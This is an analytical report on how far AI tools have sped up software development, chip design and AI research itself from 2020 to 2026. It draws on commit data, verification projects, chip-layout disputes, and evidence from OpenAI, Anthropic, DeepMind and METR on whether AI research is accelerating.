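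AI coding tools meet Brooks's standard of a tenfold gain in ten years, or 26% a year, if output is measured in commits, but not if it is measured in releases. Spread over the four years since Copilot's launch, the increase in commits averages 29% a year and the increase in releases 7%. Even 7% is more than twice the rate in the Finnish and American software records from before AI. But these figures are per developer, not per hour, and some developers are working more. The programmer Wes McKinney, for example, writes that he now gets up at five in the morning to give his agents new ideas.

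Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with the same kind of formula economists use for researchers and compute. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. If the two have equal weight, this limits the gain at a stage to 26%, however much code the AI writes. The real weights may differ, and agents also help with some of the later stages. But an elasticity this low makes it unsurprising that 17 times as much code leads to only 30% more releases.

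More releases have not led to more use either. Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Demirer and colleagues studied these and two other marketplaces, and found no increase in any of them in the total use of new apps during the first three months after launch. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. Neither problem would matter to a programmer who writes a tool for personal use.

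### Review and repairs

The company data show that the extra code is held up in review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Let's talk about LLMs*, a skeptical essay by a web programmer, quotes an example from the chief executive of the software company Tailscale. Claude writes a change in 3 minutes instead of 30, but a colleague still takes five hours to review it. The change is ready in 5 hours and 3 minutes instead of 5 hours and 30 minutes, so the whole process is only 9% faster even though the coding is ten times as fast.

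The same essay cites two industry reports on what happens after review. DORA, a research program at Google, surveys software teams every year. In 2025 it found that teams using more AI delivered changes faster, which had not been true in 2024. Their releases were also less stable, with more of them needing immediate repair or unplanned further work. DORA found no sign that faster delivery made up for the instability. Its figures for productivity and code quality also rose, but they came from developers' own impressions, so they deserve the same suspicion as METR's survey.

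According to the 2026 report from CircleCI, a company that automatically builds and tests its customers' code, most teams had little or no increase in the number of changes they completed. Only 70.8% of attempts to add changes to the main version of a program succeeded, the lowest rate in more than five years, and teams took 13% longer to repair a failure. CircleCI recommends a success rate of 90%. A team that attempts five changes a day would have 1.5 failures a day at a 70% success rate, compared with one every two days at 90%. If each repair takes an hour, the team would lose another 250 hours a year.

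These reports don't prove that AI caused the failures, since much else changed at these companies over the same years. A failed build is also less serious than it sounds, because the tests caught a mistake before it reached customers. DORA's result is more worrying because it concerns software already in use. Most likely, teams submit more code with more faults in it, then spend part of the time they saved fixing them.

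### Machine-checked proofs

Review takes so long because a person has to decide whether the code is right. Formal verification replaces part of that judgment with mathematical proof. An engineer states a property, such as that a program never crashes, and writes a proof that it holds for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step of the proof.

Few projects could afford to prove their code correct before AI. The standard example is seL4, an operating system core with 8,700 lines of C code. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 435 lines of verified code per person-year.

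Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs. If a model writes nonsense, the proof checker will reject it and the model can try again. Nobody has to read the proof, so it avoids the wait for human review that holds up ordinary AI-written code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with the verification company Theorem. Claude found bugs that people had missed for years, and had to fix some of them before it could complete the proofs.

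The announcement lists 15 authors. If all of them had worked on it full-time for a year, the project would have taken 15 person-years, or a little over six person-weeks per library. Each library would then have taken about 1/160 as much work as seL4, but the proofs in the two projects cover different things.

- **seL4.** The proof shows that the code does what a detailed specification requires. People had to write that specification, and the proof had to deal with everything the kernel does.
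- **The 123 libraries.** The proofs concern 239 small test programs that pass data to the libraries. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, they show that each test program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of a Linux machine with a RISC-V processor.

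An image-decoding library could turn every picture upside down and still pass. The libraries also needed no individual specifications, since "does not crash" means much the same for all of them. In one respect Claude's task was more demanding than the original seL4 proof, which covered the C code. Claude's proofs cover the compiled code that a processor runs, so a compiler bug could not invalidate them.

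Like lines of code, the length of the proofs doesn't measure the gain in productivity. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) gives 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion. The rough count of person-years is more useful. By that count, the gain is at least tenfold unless seL4 is more than 16 times as hard as an average library. It may be that hard, but the gain is still the clearest case of a breakthrough in any software task since 2022.

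AI's help with proofs has a smaller effect on the whole job, because hardly anyone spent time on proofs before. It mostly lets engineers do work they used to leave undone, much as Luu described for data analysis. Writing proofs can also reveal ordinary bugs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's software packages into the language of a proof checker. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs.

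Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, call this excellent news for finding bugs. They add that a checked proof is only as good as the specification and the model of the program behind it, so writing those is now the bottleneck. Keles is very optimistic about verification but also warns that verified systems can still have bugs. Brooks made the same objection to proofs in 1986. The objection is weaker for compilers and design tools, the programs that mattered most to Clemmensen, because engineers can specify what a compiler should do more precisely than what a hospital needs from its records.

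### Brooks's condition, with measured hours

A tool must remove nine-tenths of the work for a tenfold gain, and coding makes up far less than that. Philipp Dubach cites data from Software.com, which monitored 250,000 developers and found that the median developer codes for 52 minutes a day, or 11% of a 40-hour week. By Amdahl's law, a tool that wrote all the code instantly would make this developer 1.12 times as fast. If coding took up 37% of the time, the share implied by the Copilot trials, the same tool would make a developer 1.6 times as fast.

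Some reported gains already exceed the lower ceiling. If a developer releases 30% more software in the same hours, the tools must have removed at least 23% of the old work. If the doubling reported in METR's survey is real, they removed at least half. Longer hours and exaggeration could explain part of these gains, and Software.com's figure may leave out much of the time developers spend reading code or hunting for errors. But agents clearly do more than type code. Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, more than four times what Software.com's median developer spends on coding. These users chose to use an agent, though, and an hour with it doesn't replace exactly an hour of earlier work.

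The argument in 2026 is therefore about how much of the essential work, such as specification and design, agents can take over. *Let's talk about LLMs* agrees with Brooks. Its author spends most of the working week finding out what people want, writing specifications and testing prototypes, and suspects that removing all remaining accidental work would not even double productivity in many mature fields. Programmers could already generate the skeleton of a web application automatically 20 years ago, so an agent saves less on that kind of work than a newcomer would think.

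The essay also argues that we shouldn't believe people who say the latest models have changed everything, because they said the same about earlier models and were wrong. This is a poor argument, because past false alarms are a reason to demand evidence, and there is now some. Between METR's two experiments, the result of the same kind of test went from a 19% loss to a probable gain, and the November pilot found a further 1.8-fold difference between two models.

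McKinney's account is harder to dismiss because he is enthusiastic about agents. He hardly writes code any more, and his agents produce large programs in Go, a language he has never written by hand. He regards accidental complexity as a solved problem. Design remains difficult, and agents tend to propose elaborate solutions to simple problems and add unnecessary code. He found that his projects began to suffer at around 100,000 lines, when agents struggled with the clutter that earlier agents had left, which is itself a form of accidental complexity.

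Martin Casado, an investor in software companies, and the business professor Abhishek Nagaraj argue the opposite in *The 50-year-old law that governed every software company just broke* (2026). They claim that AI has made Brooks's law obsolete, because a small team at an AI company can get a better model by spending money on computing power and data instead of hiring more programmers. As evidence, they report that the larger AI companies earn nearly three times as much revenue per employee as other technology companies.

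Revenue per employee is weak evidence about productivity, since it also depends on prices and on how much customers want the product. Casado and Nagaraj also claim less than the headline suggests. They accept that Brooks was right about traditional software, but say that people can now replace some of it with AI models. If a model reads invoices well enough, nobody has to specify a program with a rule for every layout. That would reduce essential work, as buying a package did in Brooks's time, but only for jobs where customers can tolerate an occasional wrong answer.

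Direct evidence on specification and testing is mixed. In an evaluation summarized by ScienceToStartup, Claude Code wrote arguably valid formal specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark called CLEVER. But somebody had already described each problem, so the benchmark does not test the part that Brooks considered hardest. AI did worse on a larger project, in which the internet company Cloudflare had it rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for websites. One agent reviewed the code and another dealt with the review comments. According to *Let's talk about LLMs*, the first public version could not run even the default application and had many security holes. The developers had selected tests feature by feature, and left out some that check whether the program fails safely. Choosing such tests requires knowing what could go wrong, which is part of what Brooks meant by essential work.

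Newer models may do better, and MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer and colleagues expect improved AI to ease the bottlenecks. But people still have to check and finish the work of the best models of late 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. The six included the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of capabilities, but none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. For a tenfold gain, checking and finishing the work would have to take less than a tenth of the time that the whole job used to take.

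## What AI has done to chip design and manufacture, 2020 to 2026

Google was using machine learning to lay out its chips before programmers had GitHub's Copilot. In April 2020, its researchers described a program that decides where to put a chip's macros, the large ready-made blocks such as memories. Their positions affect how long the wires are, and so how fast the chip runs and how much power it uses. Designers have since also used AI to draw standard cells, the small circuits that make up most of the rest of a chip, to describe its logic in Verilog, and to help with verification.

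### Google's learned placement

Google's program, now called AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning. It learns by trial and error to raise a score based on estimates of wire length, density and congestion. It puts the macros on a grid one at a time, and a conventional algorithm then arranges the smaller cells around them. In 2021 the researchers reported in *Nature* that the program took less than six hours to match or beat the layouts of human experts.

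Google has manufactured chips with these layouts. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 layouts in one generation of Google's AI processors, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. Engineers still designed the logic, and the researchers worked for a long time before the chip team trusted the program's layouts.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, dispute that Google's program beats older methods such as simulated annealing. Annealing makes random changes to a layout and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps. In their first tests, annealing and human experts generally did better than the program. Goldie and colleagues replied that these tests were unfair. They said Cheng's team had not trained the program on other chips first, had used a twentieth as many computing processes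 to collect its practice data, had stopped the training too early, and had used test designs for outdated manufacturing processes.

Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work with Google's own pre-trained model, about ten times as many data-collecting processes, twice the recommended training and some designs for a 7-nanometer process. Annealing still scored better than the pre-trained model in six of nine cases, although the model's layouts had better timing in six. On the larger designs, human experts beat the model in five of six cases. For one four-core processor, the model ran for 64 hours and used 24 times as much computing as annealing. A commercial program from Cadence took 20 minutes and produced a layout with 30% less wire.

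The new tests answer most of Google's objections, and they are strong evidence that AlphaChip is not better in general. They don't show how well it does on Google's own designs, which outsiders can't test. Goldie and colleagues report that it clearly beat two commercial programs in a blind comparison inside Google in 2020, but the software licenses prohibit publishing such comparisons. Google is unlikely to risk an important chip on bad layouts, so its use of AlphaChip shows that the layouts are good enough, but not that another method would have done worse.

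The dispute is mostly about quality and has little bearing on how long a chip takes to design. The human experts in Cheng's tests needed less than 12 hours for each layout. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, put the time to bring out a leading-edge chip at 18 to 36 months, with a team of hundreds. Teams repeat the placement as a design changes, so faster placement saves more than 12 hours in total, but placement is still a small part of such a project.

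### Nvidia's cell library

Nvidia has reported saving much more labor. Whenever it moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw its library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells to fit the new rules. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2026 that this used to take eight people about ten months, according to PC Gamer. A program called NVCell now does it overnight on one graphics processor. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* explains that NVCell receives a reward for each rule violation it removes and a small penalty for each step it takes.

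The baseline of 80 person-months is Nvidia's own recollection, and the program may not finish the whole job. An earlier PC Gamer article, *Nvidia's GPU-powered AI is creating chips with 'better than human design'*, reported that the program could convert 92% of the library without errors. If people had to draw the other 8% by hand, and those cells were no harder than average, about 6 of the 80 person-months would remain. That would be about a 12-fold gain, still enough to meet Brooks's tenfold standard for this one task. Later versions may leave less manual work.

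The gain is much smaller for a whole chip. A team of 200 working for 18 months, the low end of Krishna and colleagues' estimate, puts in 3,600 person-months, so the 80 saved on the library are about 2% of the work. The share is smaller still if Nvidia uses the library for several chips. The saving in calendar time could matter more. If designers would otherwise have to wait for the library, they can start using a new process ten months earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that Dally doesn't think AI is close to designing a processor by itself.

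### Agents that design a processor

Since 2025, researchers have given AI agents more of the design work, including the logic. *ASIC-Agent* (2025) divides the work among specialized agents, with one that verifies the logic and another that then turns it into a physical layout. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, Mohammed (2025) used an agent to design two simple processors piece by piece. Engineers helped mainly with debugging and with synthesis, the step that turns code into gates.

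Four projects from 2026 went further. Krishna and colleagues at the start-up Verkor had their agent design a small processor from a written specification. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes agents that extended an existing processor. In August, the start-up Architect Labs announced an AI accelerator called Redwood. In November, OpenAI described how its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first chip for running AI models.

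Two of these projects tested their designs on an FPGA, a chip with circuits that can be reconfigured after manufacture. Engineers can use one to run a new design on real hardware without waiting for a factory to make the chip.

| Project | What the AI did | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verkor | Designed, tested and laid out a small processor in 12 hours | Wrote a 219-word specification and stopped the run | A layout file |
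| Extended processor | Wrote, tested and optimized the new logic | Set goals, proposed directions, approved work and decided when to stop | A design running on an FPGA |
| Redwood | Designed and verified the accelerator and wrote its software in under two weeks | Two architects wrote the specification | A design running on an FPGA |
| Jalapeño | Improved some of the circuits | Engineers at OpenAI and Broadcom led the project | A manufactured chip |

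Twelve hours is very fast for designing a complete processor, but Verkor's is simple. It starts at most one instruction per clock cycle, and Krishna and colleagues compare its speed with that of a 2011 Intel Celeron. Software analysis of its layout, for an academic 7-nanometer process, gave a clock speed of 1.48 GHz, below the 1.6 GHz the team had asked for.

The agent also had an unusually good way to check its work. Verkor's processor uses RISC-V, a public instruction set, and a free simulator called Spike shows what a RISC-V processor should do after every instruction. The agent could compare its design with Spike, find the first difference and fix it. A team inventing a new kind of accelerator has to write its own reference simulator, which may contain mistakes.

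People still had to write the specification, and small omissions mattered. Krishna and colleagues had included a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, and without it the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. The agent also made mistakes that an experienced designer would avoid, such as reasoning that fewer dependent lines of code would make a circuit faster. It eventually corrected these using timing reports, but Krishna and colleagues still think that experienced architects need to guide such systems. With that guidance, they expect teams to finish the most complex designs in 3 to 6 months instead of 18 to 36. The forecast comes from a company that makes the tool, and nobody has yet achieved this on a chip of that size.

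Redwood is a more ambitious design, but the evidence for it comes from the company, Architect Labs. According to *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Architect Labs found no hardware bugs when it moved the design from simulation to an FPGA, where the accelerator runs at 250 MHz. The company also projects that a version made in a Samsung factory would have 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano. Tests on an FPGA can reveal logic errors, but not whether the manufactured chip would meet its speed and power targets.

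Jalapeño is the only one of the four that exists as a new chip. 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, reports that it took about nine months to reach tape-out, when a team sends its finished design to the factory, compared with a usual design cycle of 18 to 24 months. By those figures, Jalapeño was two to nearly three times as fast. But chips differ a lot in difficulty, and OpenAI had an experienced partner in Broadcom. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the same team would have taken without AI.

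### What the industry surveys show

The Wilson surveys show neither fewer late projects nor more chips that work the first time, though they might if AI were already making chip design much more productive across the industry. First-silicon success had already fallen to 24% in 2022, and it fell further to 14.4% in 2024 and 5% in 2026, according to Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*. At 5%, only about 16 of the 320 participants who worked on such chips had a first version ready for production.

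Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that 75% of projects were late in 2024, up from the usual two-thirds. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* states that most projects were still late. This summary of the latest results doesn't give the number of engineers per project, so the best guide to team size is still the 2022 average of about 12 designers and 12 verification engineers. Verification took 49% of project time in 2026, only slightly less than in 2018.

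Some of the fall in first-silicon success may come from a change in who answered the survey. Until 2022, Siemens found participants through industry lists, including members of its own Verification Academy. In 2024 it began recruiting them through an outside survey company, and Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against exact comparisons across that change. The fall from 14.4% in 2024 to 5% in 2026 is harder to attribute to recruitment because both surveys recruited people in the same way, although participants skipped some questions more often in 2024. The 2026 survey also included many people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right.

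AI tools were common by then. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants reported using AI beyond trials, mostly for finding the causes of bugs, writing tests and measuring test coverage. Only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across their verification work. The survey also counted older machine learning and optimization methods as AI, so the 82.8% figure doesn't show how many teams had agents.

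This doesn't mean AI caused the failures. Foster, who runs the study, thinks the chips themselves have changed, with more software and more interactions between parts. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a finished product can fail because of the way its hardware and software interact, even when every block has passed its tests. Writing individual blocks faster does little to prevent such failures.

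First-silicon success can also fall while productivity rises. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, and that nobody was hiring enough people for four times as many designs. If that is typical, each engineer is producing more chips, even if more of them need correcting. Graham gave no data, though, and specialized chips may take less work than the general ones they replace. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four extra factory runs, according to Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, so a failed first version is not always a surprise. The surveys show no sign of a productivity gain, but they measure productivity too indirectly to rule one out.

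### From a finished design to working hardware

An extra factory run takes months and costs money. Besides fabrication, it can include making new masks, which carry the pattern for each layer, and packaging the finished chips at another plant. Engineers can test the physical chips only after these steps.

Suppose that design and verification take 24 months, which is within Krishna and colleagues' range, and that verification takes half of that time. Suppose also that each run through mask making, fabrication and packaging takes six months. The table shows what a tenfold speed-up would do, leaving out the time needed to correct the design between runs.

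| Factory runs | Total time before | With design and verification ten times as fast | With design alone ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 months | 8.4 months (3.6 times as fast) | 19.2 months (1.6 times) |
| 2 | 36 months | 14.4 months (2.5 times) | 25.2 months (1.4 times) |
| 3 | 42 months | 20.4 months (2.1 times) | 31.2 months (1.3 times) |

The 2026 survey suggests that the second and third rows are much more typical than the first. When a chip needs two runs and all the work before manufacturing is ten times as fast, manufacturing takes 12 of the 14.4 months. Making the design work instantaneous would save only another 2.4 months, while getting the first version right would save 6. So as design gets faster, using AI to find mistakes becomes more valuable than using it to write logic more quickly.

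FPGAs offer a partial way around the wait. Architect Labs says its system can usually change the design, verify it again and load it onto the FPGA within 48 hours. A company could therefore improve the design many times before ordering a chip. But an FPGA is usually much slower and less efficient than a chip built for the same job, so these improvements to the design don't yet provide much more computing power.

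### When the factories are full

Faster design also does little to relieve a shortage of manufacturing capacity. In 2026, AI data centers bought so many memory chips that other customers struggled to get enough. Android Authority reported in December that, according to the market research firm IDC, supply agreements and AI orders took up about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expected the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29% that year. Memory chips need little design work for their size, so the shortage did not come from a lack of designers. Memory makers need more factory space and equipment to raise output substantially, and new factories take years to build. A company with a new processor may therefore have to wait for the memory it needs.

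However, better designs can get more from existing factories. If engineers make a chip 10% smaller, each wafer holds about 11% more chips. In a 2023 talk, reported in Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Dally attributed recent gains in Nvidia's graphics processors to inventive design, whereas a generation earlier engineers could rely on smaller and faster transistors.

AI's reported improvements to individual circuits would add only a little to this. Another Nvidia program, PrefixRL, designs arithmetic circuits that Dally rates as 20% to 30% better than human designs. If such circuits occupied a tenth of a chip and became 25% smaller, the whole chip would shrink by 2.5%. A better overall architecture could achieve much more. If Redwood's projected 1.75-fold advantage held up in a manufactured chip no larger than Nvidia's, the same number of wafers would provide 75% more throughput on the models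 it was tested with. This gain would not require a new factory, but it would arrive only after an existing factory had made the new chips.

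## Whether faster engineering has sped up AI progress, 2025 to 2026

If better tools help engineers build even better tools faster, the effect should be strongest at companies whose engineers use AI to build AI. They can use each improvement immediately in the next round of development, and many rounds involve only software, so they don't have to wait for a chip factory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published on whether this is happening. Their answers differ, partly because they measured different things.

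### What would count as evidence

Evidence that faster engineering has sped up AI progress has to come from results, because the amount of code written and the number of agents running are only inputs to research. One such result would be capability rising faster once engineers adopt the new tools. Another would be algorithmic efficiency rising faster, so that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls more steeply than before. Efficiency is the more direct measure, because a company can't improve it just by buying more chips.

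Capability rises when a company buys more chips, so if it starts rising faster, it is necessary to check whether compute has also started growing faster. Suppose a model gains five points on some index each time the compute used to train it doubles, and a company quadruples its training compute every year. Compute then adds ten points a year. If the index starts rising by 15 points a year, either compute has begun to grow eightfold each year or something else has changed.

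METR (2026) explained in July that estimating AI's share of progress also requires estimating the contributions of human researchers and training compute. The effects of faster engineering also take time to measure, because nobody can test a model until it is built. Agents that researchers adopted in the summer of 2026 may have had little effect on the models released that fall.

### What OpenAI's agents do

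OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how quickly its research staff came to rely on coding agents. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

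In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) added estimates of how often agents finish a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

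These rates don't measure how much faster the researchers work. The table shows how many times as fast, on average, a researcher would get through tasks that take three hours by hand if they used an agent. It assumes the researcher spends some time explaining each task to the agent and checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent fails.

| Time spent explaining and checking | Agent succeeds 23% of the time | Agent succeeds 46% of the time |
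|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.21 | 1.68 |
| 30 minutes | 1.07 | 1.42 |
| 90 minutes | 0.79 | 0.96 |

Doubling the success rate falls far short of doubling the speed, and a researcher who needs 90 minutes to explain and check the work would do better without the agent. The calculation understates the agent's benefit in one respect, because a failed attempt can be a useful start. In the months before the September report, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so researchers often correct an agent instead of starting again. They can also run several agents at once.

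The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers give to agents, and OpenAI warned that delegation may have changed. The agents have improved more than the figures suggest if researchers now trust them with harder work than in March, and less if researchers have learned to pick tasks that suit them.

The kind of task matters as well. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. Having agents monitor training runs saves people a lot of attention, but the runs take just as long unless an agent catches a fault that would have ruined one. As of August, agents also did very little high-level planning.

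Use of the agents grew much faster than their success rate. The median researcher's daily AI use rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, partly because of a switch to more expensive models. These figures measure use rather than benefit, and OpenAI does not expect overall progress to rise as quickly.

A hypothetical question in the November study gives a better idea of what the agents are worth. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute to keep frontier coding agents. If 60% of the team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person 1.67 times as productive.

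The two answers together allow a rough estimate for research as a whole. If losing 40% of the people hurts as much as losing 30% of the compute, and labor and compute combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1, then compute has a weight of 59% and labor 41%. Either loss cuts research input by 19%, so agents that make up for it must raise research input by about 23%, which is useful but far from a doubling. The estimate depends on guesses by people who have never had to make the trade. If they imagined falling back on older agents, it also leaves out whatever those agents contribute.

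OpenAI also ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any earlier month since tracking began in January 2025, but it had much more compute by then. Even so, it still seems to have been short of compute. In August, new security restrictions cut the compute used for one type of training on its Astra models by 59% in a week, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, as one would expect if researchers had experiments waiting.

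### Anthropic's estimates of its own speed-up

Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up rose during 2026. The February estimate relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) objected in May that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR had also found in earlier research that people answer such questions inaccurately, as the developers in its 2025 trial did.

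The April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks, put the speedup in progress due to AI "well short of" a lasting doubling. It added that AI was helping mainly with engineering rather than with judgment about what to research. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. Each contributor was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2021–24.

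Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much more researchers get done if they produce eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding, and the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, their output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that changing the elasticity makes little difference. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who code faster will spend less time coding, so coding must have sped up by much more than eightfold to produce eight times as many lines. They spend the time they save on other work, and their total output still rises nearly threefold.

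The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task as without it. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and the gain in researchers' output to 2.1-fold. Agents also write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion, and one thought verbosity and low-value code together could invalidate it.

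Even a 2.8-fold gain in labor would not double the pace of research, because experiments need compute. If labor has a weight of 0.55, an estimate Kwa took from another researcher, research speeds up 1.8-fold, or 1.5-fold after the correction for verbosity. Both figures are compatible with Anthropic's statement in April, although "well short" fits 1.5-fold better.

By August the public version of Anthropic's risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated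 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### The break in Anthropic's trend

METR then looked for the effect in the models themselves. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone has come to the test needed to check Clemmensen's claim. METR spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, and examined internal figures on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay for the work but gave METR free use of its models.

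METR measured capability with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

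That is a stronger result than any count of code or agents, but it depends on how the scores are analyzed. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

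The 80% is a judgment that outsiders can't check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, which would be the most direct evidence, among the things that METR saw but could not describe.

If the figure of 1.9 is right, software progress must have sped up by more than that. Suppose growth in compute used to account for half of progress, as in Forethought's simulations, and continued at the same rate. For total progress to become 1.9 times as fast, software progress must have become 2.8 times as fast. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would have made software progress 2.4 times as fast, well above the 1.5 to 1.8 implied by Kwa's calculation. Part of the difference could be real, since Kwa counted only help with coding and used data that ended in June,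 while METR's data ran into the fall. Or the index may exaggerate the acceleration.

### An earlier break with another cause

A capability trend can also speed up without any feedback. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR's measure of the length of task that models can complete began to grow 40% faster that October. Claude Code did not launch until February 2025, so agents can't have caused either change. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

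So a new training method can nearly double the pace of progress by itself, at least for a time. This earlier change does not explain METR's result, because METR's baseline period starts at about the same time and already includes most of the faster growth. But another method of this kind could have arrived in late 2025. The main reason to think that AI mattered more is METR's interviews and internal data, which the public can't read in full.

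In another analysis, Epoch AI tested whether such changes are real. It fitted several curves to past scores, including a straight line and one that bends upward, and checked how well each predicted scores not used to fit it. An accelerating curve did better on three of four measures: Epoch's index, METR's task lengths on a logarithmic scale, and a collection of mathematics tests. This method guards against mistaking noise for acceleration, but it can't separate the effects of compute, spending and engineering effort, because all of them affect the same scores.

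The scale of an index also affects whether progress appears to speed up. A rise from 100 to 110 and a later rise from 140 to 150 count as equal progress only because of how the index combines its tests. With a different scale, the same models could show steady progress or a slowdown. METR's measure uses hours of human work, which is easier to interpret, but it has too few tasks that the best models can't do. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

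### DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind found no acceleration in its own progress. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organizational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

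In November, The News International reported on an interview that appeared to contradict this. DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

Both statements could be true. Since ideas get harder to find, AI could supply much of the research and still only keep the trend steady, much as Moss suggested in 1998. The acceleration may also have begun too recently for DeepMind to see it in October. But an executive's remark in an interview, made without figures, is much weaker evidence than the company's own index.

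DeepMind's result is the best evidence against a general acceleration. It does not refute METR's finding about Anthropic, because one company may use agents better or face different bottlenecks, and the two indexes may combine their tests differently. But AI was writing most of the code at both companies and only one found a break in its trend, so having AI write most of the code is evidently not enough to cause a break.

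### Choosing better experiments

Compute is the obvious candidate for a bottleneck. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), based on interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, concluded that compute would probably hold back even fully automated research. More code makes the problem worse because each new idea needs compute to test. Better judgment about which ideas to test would help.

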